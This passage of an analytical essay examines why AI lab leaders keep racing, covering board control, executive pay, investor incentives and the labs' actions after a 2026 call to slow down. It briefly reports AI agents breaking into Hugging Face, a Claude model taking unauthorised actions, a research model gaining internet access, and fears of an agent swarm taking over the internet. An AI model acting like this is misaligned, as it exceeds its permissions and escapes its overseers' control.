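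By October the founders seemed to have taken over much of this power. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees' own class of shares, which excludes the founders, votes only on limited matters. If Mowshowitz is right, Amodei's colleagues are the people best placed to protect him from the trustees.

Some of the rules that matter here are hard to find. loops found nothing in Anthropic's pre-sale certificate of incorporation that let other shareholders override the trust, and inferred that the override mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was not public on 7 October. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, reports that the trust can block important decisions on terms that Anthropic had not disclosed.

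Amodei has kept his job after a decision that lost Anthropic business. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for any lawful purpose, because that could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the models. The Pentagon also labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could drive away other customers. Investors still bought shares in November at a price that valued Anthropic at more than a trillion dollars. But restricting what customers do with a model costs much less than delaying the next one, and investors may have expected Anthropic's growth elsewhere to make up for the lost business.

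### What hired managers stand to lose

Alphabet and Microsoft come closer to Russell's description, because their chief executives are hired managers. Page and Brin together hold just over half of Alphabet's votes, so they could have Pichai dismissed, which the other shareholders could not do even combined. The head of Google DeepMind reports to Pichai.

Part of Pichai's pay depends on how Alphabet's shareholder return compares with those of the other companies in the S&P 100, an index of the largest American companies. The three-year package that Alphabet disclosed in March 2026 is worth up to $692 million, including stock with a target value of $126 million that is tied to this comparison. He can receive anything from none of this stock to twice the target. If slowing AI development lowered Alphabet's relative return enough to cut his award from the maximum to the target, he would receive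 about $126 million less.

This gives him a reason to avoid slowing down alone, but little reason to beat a particular lab. Overtaking Microsoft would move Alphabet up only one place out of a hundred. A slowdown that also held back Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia, which are all in the index, should cost him less than one that affected only Google. Much of the rest of the package rewards growth in Alphabet's self-driving car and drone delivery businesses, which are unrelated to the chatbot race.

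Google's leaders also faced questions from employees about holding back. By 2022 the company had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, which it had not widely released. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, employees asked at a company meeting whether Google had missed an opportunity. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, answered that the company had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because mistakes could damage its reputation.

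Google hurried to announce a rival to ChatGPT within about two months. The chatbot made a factual error in an advertisement, and Alphabet lost roughly $100 billion in market value in a day. Pichai kept his job. He may have feared losing it, and Page and Brin might have been less patient if he had refused to respond. But Google also had a search business to defend, which would have given any owner a reason to hurry.

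Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so investors could replace the directors if Nadella disappointed them. Most of his pay is stock, and the number of shares in his performance awards depends partly on how Microsoft's return compares with the S&P 500's. He is the only one of the six whose pay clearly includes a penalty for letting a product become dangerous, although the penalty covers hacking rather than AI risks.

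Microsoft tied executive pay to security after hackers broke into the email accounts of senior US officials. From July 2024, cybersecurity determined a third of the individual-performance part of each top executive's bonus. Chief executive Satya Nadella had also asked the board to reduce his bonus for the previous year, and the board cut it roughly in half, to $5.2 million. His total pay that year still rose by 63 percent, to $79 million, because his stock awards grew. Boards can evidently tie pay to safety, but the penalty will matter little to executives if it is a small fraction of what they earn from growth.

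Nadella's experience also suggests that a chief executive can slow some projects without being fired. In April 2025 Microsoft said it was slowing or pausing some early-stage data centre projects, including one worth $1 billion in Ohio. It did so for commercial reasons and kept spending heavily elsewhere. Investors might react differently to a pause whose only benefit was to reduce a danger to everyone.

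### Founders whom nobody can fire

Founders with voting control have less reason to fear investors, so they should be the ones who slow down if that fear is what makes lab leaders race. Zuckerberg holds about 60 percent of Meta's votes, according to Webull, and draws a salary of $1. Yet in October 2026 KSL listed a report that Meta was considering a record $95 billion share sale to fund its AI expansion. A founder who was racing only to satisfy investors would be unlikely to ask them for more money to expand.

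Zuckerberg is an imperfect test because he has expressed much less fear of AI than Amodei or Altman, and may simply want to build it. Musk is a better test because he has warned of annihilation but kept building AI. He controls SpaceX through shares with extra votes. Press reports on the company's listing said that his stock awards depend on its market value and on goals such as settling people on Mars. He could forgo those awards and remain one of the richest people in the world.

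The job-loss explanation therefore doesn't easily fit three of the six companies. Investors can't vote out Amodei, Musk or Zuckerberg, yet all three race. They also show no obvious sign of going more slowly than Pichai or Nadella, who have more to fear from a board.

Six people are too few to prove much, and they differ in more than job security. Investors may accept weak voting rights only from founders they expect to be ambitious. If investors choose founders who want to grow fast, they don't need the power to fire them for being slow. Investors have also become more willing to accept weak voting rights. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, showing that 41 percent of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades.

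### How OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman and lost

OpenAI's directors had more freedom than most to dismiss a chief executive. In 2023 a nonprofit controlled the company, and its board had a duty to the mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors removed Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day. In their statement, the directors said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They gave no examples, which made it hard for anyone else to support them.

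Microsoft learned of Altman's dismissal minutes before the public did. By Monday it had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to take the jobs unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Sutskever also signed, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Several investors pressed for Altman's return and considered suing.

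Besides their loyalty, the employees had a financial reason to want him back. They were about to sell some of their shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale was likely to collapse if he stayed away. Some later told Business Insider that they had felt pressure to sign and had not really wanted to work at Microsoft.

Altman was chief executive again within five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, but D'Angelo kept his. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board. Altman returned to the board in March 2024.

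Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, though people often describe the removal as a fight between safety and speed. According to OpenAI's summary, a law firm that reviewed the removal for the new board concluded that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concern about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI commissioned that review, so it is not a neutral source, though Shear had less reason to protect Altman.

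Toner gave more detail in a May 2024 podcast. She said that Altman had told the board about ChatGPT only after it was public, had given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and had tried to push her off the board after she published a paper he disliked. The paper compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic on the release of new models. Directors can't judge whether a company is going too fast if they receive inaccurate accounts of its safety work, so trust and safety are harder to separate than OpenAI's summary implies.

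Sutskever testified in Musk's lawsuit in October 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Much of its evidence came from Murati, and he had not checked all of it with the people involved. He also testified that, in the days after the dismissal, the directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, but it did not go ahead. He recalled that when executives warned that OpenAI might collapse without Altman, Toner answered that letting this happen could be consistent with the mission.

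Altman was the one moving quickly, and the investors wanted him back, so none of this shows investors punishing a chief executive for caution. The directors discovered that their legal power to dismiss him was of little use if the staff would leave with him and another company would pay for their computers. Anthropic's trust would face much the same problem if it tried to remove Amodei against his colleagues' wishes.

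A chief executive who wanted to slow down might be safer if her staff would quit with her, because the board would then hesitate to fire her for being careful. Their loyalty could not depend on the rising value of their shares, however, since a slowdown might reduce that value.

OpenAI has since changed its structure. Under an October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, a nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, and a safety committee can stop a model's release. So the agreement should protect a chief executive who delays a model because it is dangerous, but it might not last. An expert told Fortune that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify it to make a share sale easier.

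### Whether boards forgive a bad year for everyone

The reputation explanation assumes that boards are lenient when a whole industry does badly. Dirk Jenter and Fadi Kanaan tested this in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation* (2015), using 3,365 departures of chief executives from large American companies between 1993 and 2009. They split each company's share returns into a part explained by its industry and a part specific to the company. If boards didn't blame chief executives for bad luck shared across the industry, the industry part should have had no effect on dismissals.

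When an industry's performance fell from the best tenth to the worst tenth, the chance that a board would force out its chief executive doubled. A decline in the whole stock market also led to more dismissals, but the effect was smaller. These findings contradict the older evidence that Devenow and Welch cite.

Boards may be blaming chief executives for bad luck. Jenter and Kanaan also considered that boards may learn more about ability in hard times than in easy ones, and so discover in a recession that their chief executive was never very good. Either way, doing what other managers do protects a manager less than the theory suggests.

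The finding suggests that racing is less safe for the leader of an AI lab than it looks, because she may lose her job if the boom ends in a crash, even if she kept pace with everyone else. But it also gives leaders a reason not to stop together. If all the labs slowed down and their shares fell, some boards might dismiss the leaders who had agreed to it. If a chief executive's chance of dismissal doubled from, say, 2 percent a year to 4 percent, that would be unpleasant but would hardly decide a question about human extinction. The result is also more relevant to Microsoft than to Meta, because most companies in the study had boards that could freely dismiss their chief executives.

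### Money, staff and the share price

Investors can refuse to fund a founder even when they can't fire her. SoftBank used this power at OpenAI in 2025, when it led an investment of up to $40 billion but reserved the right to halve the total if the company did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI restructured in October. Russell's lab chiefs may have meant this kind of pressure when they talked about investors, and it affects founders with voting control as much as hired managers.

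How much this pressure matters depends on how long a lab can go without new money. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, and Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion from its November share sales. The total, about $248 billion, is three and a half times the $70.7 billion it has to pay in the year after September, so it could probably survive a slow year. But its total commitments are roughly $900 billion, more than three times its cash, so it could not stay slow for long unless it renegotiated them or its existing models kept earning.

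Anthropic also ties its prospects to speed. According to Mowshowitz, its prospectus describes a plan to have AI improve its own successors, and warns that the company would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. Investors who bought shares on that basis could fairly complain about a leader who abandoned the plan, even if they couldn't remove him.

Researchers can leave faster than investors can. In mid-2025 Meta offered some researchers at rival labs packages reportedly worth more than $100 million, and a lab that seemed to have given up the lead would be easy to recruit from. Yet staff can also leave because a lab is going too fast. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI, resigned in May 2024, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic. The July 2026 employee statement suggests that many staff share this concern. Tyler Johnston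 of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune that such agreement among staff of bitter rivals was "striking". Nobody seems to have measured whether a lab that slowed down would lose more people than it attracted.

A falling share price would hurt founders directly, but probably not enough to explain their conduct. Each of Anthropic's co-founders has about 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the $83 offer price. If a slowdown cut the price by a third, each would lose almost $7 billion. But they have pledged to give away 80 percent, so each would keep about $2.7 billion instead of $4 billion, which would hardly change how they live.

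A falling share price can still change a founder's mind. It makes employees who are paid partly in shares poorer, and so easier to hire away, and the company has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount of money. Meta's shares lost about three quarters of their value between September 2021 and November 2022, while Zuckerberg spent billions on virtual reality. Investors publicly urged him to spend less but could not force him to. He then laid off 11,000 people and promised a "year of efficiency", though he went on funding virtual reality.

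## What AI's investors are rewarded for

An investor who thinks AI shares are overpriced can protect her clients by selling. But if she thinks AI is dangerous, selling does little to reduce the danger, because someone else would own the shares and the lab would keep the money it had already raised. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated in *The Impact of Impact Investing* that when ethical investors sell companies they disapprove of, those companies' cost of raising money barely changes. Refusing to buy new shares would more directly deny a lab money, but only if nobody else bought them.

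Nearly all the evidence about investors' doubts concerns price. An investor refusing to buy into a lab despite expecting its value to rise, or offering cheaper funding to a lab that agreed to slow down, would be better evidence of concern about danger.

### The cost of differing from an index

Tracking error measures how much the gap between a fund's return and its benchmark's return varies. It is normally the standard deviation of that gap over a year.

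Suppose AI companies make up 30 percent of an index. A manager who thinks they are overpriced puts only 15 percent of her fund into them. That year AI shares double and all other shares gain 5 percent. The index returns 33.5 percent and her fund 19.25 percent, so she trails the index by about 14 percentage points.

The next year AI shares halve, and other shares gain another 5 percent. If she again starts the year with half the index's weight in AI, she loses about 7 percent while the index loses 20 percent. Over the two years her fund gains 10.5 percent and the index 7.2 percent. She was right, but some of her clients probably left after the first year, and she may have lost her job.

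Clients often limit tracking error, a measure of how far a fund's return strays from its index's, in the manager's contract. Suppose AI shares make up 30 percent of the index, and the gap between their return and other shares' typically varies by 40 points a year. A manager who held half the index's weight in AI shares would have a tracking error of about 6 points (15 percent of 40). A limit of 3 points would oblige her to keep at least 22.5 percent of the fund in AI shares, even if she thought they were overpriced. The manager of an index fund has even less choice, because her job is to copy the index.

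### What fund managers say and what they hold

Bank of America surveys professional investors every month about their views and holdings. In November 2025, for the first time since 2005, more of them thought companies were investing too much than too little (Lichtenberg, 2025, *For the first time in 20 years, AI bubble fears*). A year later, that majority had reached a record (John, 2026, *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*).

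| Survey | Managers and their assets | Doubts | Holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 202, $550 billion | 53% saw a bubble in AI shares; a net 20% said companies were overinvesting | 3.7% in cash, which is low |
| February 2026 | 162, $440 billion | About 35% said companies were overinvesting | 3.4% in cash; many held more shares than their benchmarks did |
| October 2026 | 161, $453 billion | 45% expected an AI bubble in 2027; 42% did not | A net 37% were overweight in technology |
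| November 2026 | 169, $461 billion | A net 38% said companies were overinvesting | A net 12% were overweight in technology; 3.6% in cash |

A manager is overweight in technology if she holds more of it than her benchmark does, and underweight if she holds less. The net figure is the share of managers who are overweight minus the share who are underweight, as 东方财富网's *美银全球基金经理调查：科技股净超配比例现2006年以来最大降幅* (2026) explains. If 40 percent are overweight and 28 percent are underweight, the net figure is 12 percent. This doesn't mean technology makes up 12 percent of anyone's fund.

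The October answers seem contradictory. Technology holdings had risen to their highest level since August 2020 (金融界, *美银调查拉响“拥挤警报*, 2026), yet nearly half of the managers expected a bubble. *Los gestores temen una burbuja de IA en 2027* (García Villarejo, 2026) describes them as fearing a bubble but increasing their bet.

But the managers who feared a bubble may not have been the ones who bought. If 50 percent were overweight and 13 percent underweight, the net figure would be 37 percent, and the 45 percent who expected a bubble could all have been among those who weren't overweight. Even a manager who feared a bubble and bought anyway might have planned to sell before the crash, as hedge funds did in the technology bubble. A manager can also consistently think that companies overinvest and own technology shares, because if Microsoft buys too many chips, the chip maker's shareholders benefit,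 at least for a while.

In November the share of managers who named an AI bubble as the biggest risk rose from 23 to 34 percent, according to Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026), and their net overweight in technology fell by more than in any month since June 2006. Hedge funds had already cut their technology holdings in October at the fastest pace in at least a decade (Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slash tech exposure at fastest pace in a decade*). Evidently, tracking error doesn't stop professional investors from selling when they are worried enough.

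Fund managers may also have sold technology shares because selling had become safer for their careers. An index of semiconductor shares had fallen 27 percent since early October, so a manager who cut her holdings in November was not alone. Few moved into cash, and more were still overweight in technology than underweight. But only 16 percent wanted companies to increase capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020, according to *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026).

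The surveys cover only a small part of the world's professional investors. The bubble in their questions is a financial one, so a manager who named it as her greatest fear could still consider AI perfectly safe.

A manager who did worry about the danger could vote for shareholder proposals about it without adding to her tracking error. In February 2024, Apple's shareholders cast 37.5 percent of their votes for a proposal that the company report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines. Norway's sovereign fund voted for it. The proposal was mainly about issues like discrimination and jobs, so the vote shows that investors will press a company about AI, but not that they fear a catastrophe.

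### Why technology companies keep spending

Sundar Pichai told investors in July 2024 that for Alphabet "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing". Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he thought the risk of moving too slowly was higher.

Building extra data centres can be sensible even for an executive who expects to waste the money. Suppose they would lose $100 billion if demand disappointed, but without them the company would lose $500 billion of business if demand was strong. Building them is worthwhile if the chance of strong demand is above one in six. At one in five, the executive should build, even though she thinks there is an 80 percent chance that critics will later call it a mistake. She would make the same choice if she owned the whole company.

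Her calculation excludes harm to outsiders and counts business taken from rivals as a gain. Both choices fit the competition explanation. Pichai and Zuckerberg were also comparing financial risks, so their remarks don't show how dangerous they think AI is.

In April 2026 Alphabet raised its planned capital spending for the year to between $180 billion and $190 billion, and its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, cited "unprecedented internal and external demand" (Fortune, 2026). In July the company added another $15 billion. Its shares fell by more than 7 percent, even though it had just reported its largest quarterly profit ever, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*.

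Investors grew more hostile to heavy spending in October. Meta's shares fell after results that looked strong at first, because its data centres were consuming more cash than the business produced (Phillips 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). By the end of the month, fears about spending had helped cut $1 trillion from the value of the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies, many of them in technology (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*).

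The companies kept spending. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, compiled their plans for 2026:

| Planned capital spending, $ billion | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | at least 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |

Only Microsoft reduced its plan between July and October, which it blamed on other companies delivering capacity late. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Customers were still buying, which gave the executives some support. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) described demand for AI in the October results as "hot" and the spending as "monstrous".

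It is therefore hard to argue that shareholders are forcing these companies to spend as fast as possible, but they don't reward falling behind either. By late July, Microsoft's shares had lost 21 percent in 2026 on concerns that it was falling behind despite its heavy spending, according to Fortune (2026). Investors seem to want their company to win while spending less. A chief executive who cut spending to make AI safer might please them at first but disappoint them once a rival's product pulled ahead.

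### Venture and sovereign funds

Venture capitalists invest mostly other people's money. Their clients typically pay them about 2 percent of the fund each year and 20 percent of any profit. On a $1 billion fund that lasts ten years, the fees come to roughly $200 million even if every investment fails.

The profit share rewards risk because the partners take part of the gains but hardly any of the losses. Suppose they put a whole $1 billion fund into a lab that has a 15 percent chance of returning six times the money and otherwise returns nothing. Their clients would lose $100 million on average, before fees and the partners' share of any profit. But the partners would earn $150 million on average, because they have a 15 percent chance of receiving a fifth of the $5 billion profit. A safe investment that returned 1.3 times the money would earn them only $60 million.

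The partners also have to persuade clients to invest in their next fund. If losing everything would cost them another $200 million in future fees, the gamble would be worth about −$20 million to them, and they would choose the safe investment. Andrew Metrick and Ayako Yasuda studied 238 private equity funds in *The Economics of Private Equity Funds* (2010). They estimated that about two thirds of partners' expected revenue came from payments that don't depend on performance, which makes raising the next fund very important to them.

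This restrains venture capitalists less when they all make the same bet. If every fund backed AI labs and lost, clients might forgive them all, and the gamble would again be worth $150 million to the partners. A partner who refused to invest in a successful lab would have to explain to her clients why hers was the only fund that hadn't invested.

The evidence that venture capitalists herd is mixed. In *Capital Market Myopia* (1985), William Sahlman and Howard Stevenson described how venture firms backed 43 makers of the same kind of computer disk drive. Each investment looked reasonable on its own, but the market could support far fewer companies. However, Paul Gompers, Anna Kovner, Josh Lerner and David Scharfstein found in *Venture Capital Investment Cycles* (2008) that when share prices rose in an industry, the venture firms with the most experience in it increased their investments most,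 and those investments did not do significantly worse as a result. The firms seem to have been responding to real opportunities. This conclusion carries some weight because Scharfstein helped create the theory of reputational herding.

Young venture capital firms seem to feel the pressure to raise money. Gompers found in *Grandstanding in the Venture Capital Industry* (1996) that they took companies public earlier than established firms did, and at prices further below the shares' subsequent trading price. An early success helped them raise another fund, at their existing clients' expense.

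Sovereign funds don't have to raise their next fund from clients, but they answer to governments that may want more than a financial return. Abu Dhabi's MGX, which invests in several rival labs, is part of the emirate's effort to become an AI centre. The labs need the money, and in a July 2025 message to staff that Wired published, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states, although he disliked the prospect of enriching dictators.

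No large investor seems to have publicly sold or refused a stake in a frontier lab because AI is dangerous. Some may have refused privately, which would be hard to detect because other investors were eager to buy. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long warned about extinction from AI, is perhaps the clearest case of an investor who had doubts because of the danger. He led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and told Semafor two years later that he was torn, because the company cared about safety but was also one more lab. His reasons resemble Amodei's argument for taking part. He was investing his own money, so fees and clients can't explain his choice.

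Other investors show no sign of private doubt. Marc Andreessen, whose venture firm has backed OpenAI and xAI, wrote in 2023 that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, which he called "a form of murder".

People who bought Anthropic's shares in November 2026 had received a warning about existential risk in the prospectus, but Mowshowitz notes that it was brief. He thinks the prospectus played down both the danger and what the company would give up for safety. Buyers may have disbelieved the warning, overlooked it or decided that their own purchases would make no difference.

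### Owning several rivals

Common ownership means that the same investors own shares in competing companies. These investors gain less when one company takes business from another, because they also own shares in the company that loses it.

In the earlier race between two labs, each founder lost a further 200 in a disaster, and each did better by going fast whatever the other did. Suppose investors share in all the founders' gains and losses. One investor owns a fifth of Lab A, and another owns a tenth of each lab.

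| | Owner of a fifth of Lab A | Owner of a tenth of each lab |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs go slowly | 9 | 9 |
| Only Lab A goes fast | 12.6 | 7 |
| Only Lab B goes fast | 1.4 | 7 |
| Both labs go fast | 5 | 5 |

The investor who owns only Lab A wants it to race, whatever Lab B does. The common owner receives a tenth of the prize whichever lab wins and bears a tenth of both labs' losses, so she wants each lab to slow down even if the other keeps racing. If she controlled both labs, she could end the race without a law or treaty, but she would still ignore harm to people who own neither lab.

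Many investors own stakes in several competing AI companies. Microsoft, which owned about 27 percent of OpenAI, agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion. Large index funds own shares in Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. But some of these investors also profit from the race between labs. Nvidia sells chips to all the labs, so a slowdown could cost it more in lost sales than it gained from its stakes in them becoming safer.

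*Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives* (Antón, Ederer, Giné and Schmalz, 2023) proposes that investors who own shares in rival companies can reduce competition through managers' pay, without ordering anyone to compete less. A chief executive whose wealth rises steeply with her company's value has a strong reason to cut costs and take customers from rivals. If her shareholders also own the rivals, they have less reason to tie her pay so closely to the company's value, or to object when the board ties it more loosely.

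Antón and colleagues found that executives' wealth depended less on company performance at American companies with higher common ownership. They found the same pattern when they compared companies whose common ownership had increased with similar ones where it had not. This resembles Aggarwal and Samwick's idea that shareholders use pay to soften competition, except that here the shareholders do so because they also own shares in competitors.

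Other researchers doubt that common owners have much influence. David Walker, a law professor, argued in 2019 that executive pay was an implausible way for common owners to reduce competition. In *Who's Paying Attention?* (2020), Erik Gilje, Todd Gormley and Doron Levit pointed out that common ownership affects managers only if investors notice how one company's decisions affect the rest of their portfolios, and an index fund that owns thousands of companies may not notice. They found that the growth of index investing could even weaken managers' reasons to consider rivals' shareholders.

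The best-known evidence that common ownership raises prices is also disputed. José Azar, Schmalz and Isabel Tecu reported in 2018 that air fares were 3 to 7 percent higher because airlines shared owners. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone replied in 2022 that the link came from the airlines' market shares, which are part of the usual measure of common ownership, rather than from who owned them.

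Even if Antón and colleagues are right, common owners probably have little influence over the frontier labs through pay, because they control few of the boards and can't take away the founders' shares.

Investors who own stakes in competing labs might also be sued if they pressed all the labs to slow down. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their stakes in competing coal companies to reduce the supply of coal. The fund companies denied it, but in August 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed.

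## What the companies did after calling for a slowdown

Before September 2026, a lab leader who called for a slowdown risked looking weak. Once the heads of four labs had done so within a day, a leader who privately wanted to slow down could say it without standing out. Slowing down was also safer, because investors could attribute a late model to caution rather than incompetence. The next three months are therefore a rough test of the explanations for the labs' conduct. The test is rough because a lab that slowed down could still lose customers.

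### The call and the first reactions

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn from them how to control dangerous ones. He wrote that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

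The endorsements from Altman, Musk and Hassabis were brief. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Neither remark contained a commitment. Satya Nadella told Microsoft's staff in an internal memo that companies must take time to make the technology safe. The memo is slightly better evidence of his views than a public statement would be, though chief executives know that memos can leak.

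Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed. He told a conference on 15 September that AI companies should "run as fast as you can", and that they should hold back products until they knew they were safe instead of begging the government to intervene. The day before, President Trump had phoned Huang while he was on stage at another event and called the growing concern about AI a "hoax". Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown, so Huang had an interest in opposing one. But he had a point about the labs, which were free to hold back products on their own.

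Investors had their first chance to react on Monday 14 September, and they mainly sold shares in companies that supply AI hardware. Nvidia closed down 3.3 percent, and the memory makers Micron and Sandisk fell about 5 percent, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose between 1 and 2 percent that morning, Roytburg (2026) reported in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, said that if progress slowed, these three companies could stop building data centres and profit from the ones they already had.

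Shareholders in some of the largest AI developers therefore seemed to expect to gain from a slowdown, which fits poorly with the view that investors force labs to race. But the gain Luria described depended on everybody slowing down together. He also doubted that a slowdown would happen, because the labs had not announced a halt to training: "Until they say that, they're not actually slowing down."

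The market as a whole fell only slightly, with the Nasdaq Composite losing 0.56 percent. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) lists other reasons for investors to sell that day, including higher oil prices, rising bond yields and an expected increase in interest rates.

### OpenAI's pauses and its delayed share offering

Two labs had already paused some training before Amodei's essay. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). Two weeks later Anthropic revealed that, after two incidents reported in late July, it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. In one of the incidents, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*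 (Nolan, 2026) links both pauses to fears about rogue agents.

OpenAI then paused training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI describes the episode in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) and says its frontier training now runs without live internet access.

These pauses show that a lab can stop alone for a few weeks without its chief executive losing his job. They reveal much less about why labs race, because a lab's leaders and owners would have stopped whether they were worried about their reputations, lawsuits or humanity. A pause to repair a specific failure is easy to explain to investors, and carrying on might have led to another break-in for which OpenAI alone would have taken the blame.

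Altman also said he had postponed OpenAI's initial public offering because of safety work, and called September an "ill-advised moment" for it, according to Ma (2026), *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. Garfinkle (2026), *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, reported that market conditions were not the reason.

But *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI was already considering delaying its IPO to 2027 in June, before the Hugging Face break-in, because Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. Safety may have been an additional reason for a delay that Altman already wanted, or just a better reason to give in public.

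### The White House Accord

On 29 September, fifteen days after the "hoax" call, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with Trump. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Amodei wrote that the Accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to his proposal for outside evaluators.

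The White House announced deadlines on 3 December. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

None of these deadlines limits how fast a company may improve its models, so Nvidia could accept them without giving up Huang's objection to a slowdown. The competition explanation predicts that labs will slow down once they have a verifiable way to do it together. The deadlines don't provide one, so that prediction remains untested. However, outside auditors could make a later agreement easier to check.

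A joint slowdown also needs a definition. In mid-November, Leicht (2026) wrote of pacing in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means". Without an agreed meaning, it is difficult to say whether a company has kept or broken its promise.

### What Anthropic did alone

The only step Amodei took alone in September was to let in outside evaluators, which he called the key to verifying any promise to slow down. A leader waiting for rivals would be expected to take this step, because it makes an agreement with them more feasible without slowing the leader's own company much. A leader who wanted to look responsible with little sacrifice might also take it.

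Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff, and METR used this access to estimate how much the company had sped up. METR's researchers believed that help from AI accounted for much of the speedup, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Publishing the estimate may have embarrassed Anthropic in front of people who wanted it to slow down, but the company was about to sell shares, and the news may have pleased buyers.

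In October, Mowshowitz interpreted Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company would accept the evaluators, but that any other pacing would have to apply across the industry. Companies also kept releasing new models. Meta announced Muse Wonder on 12 October, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

On 30 November, eleven days after trading began, Amodei announced two steps that went beyond this reading of the prospectus. The first is that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research that improves the capabilities of later models. Amodei called this an experiment. He proposed that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first and let a government agency lengthen it.

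Second, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, which makes it the clearest voluntary slowdown of the period.

Anthropic had also already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to working on alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others were following them, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Moving staff is better evidence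 of concern about risk than writing an essay, because engineers who are fixing security holes aren't making the next model more capable.

### Why the shares rose

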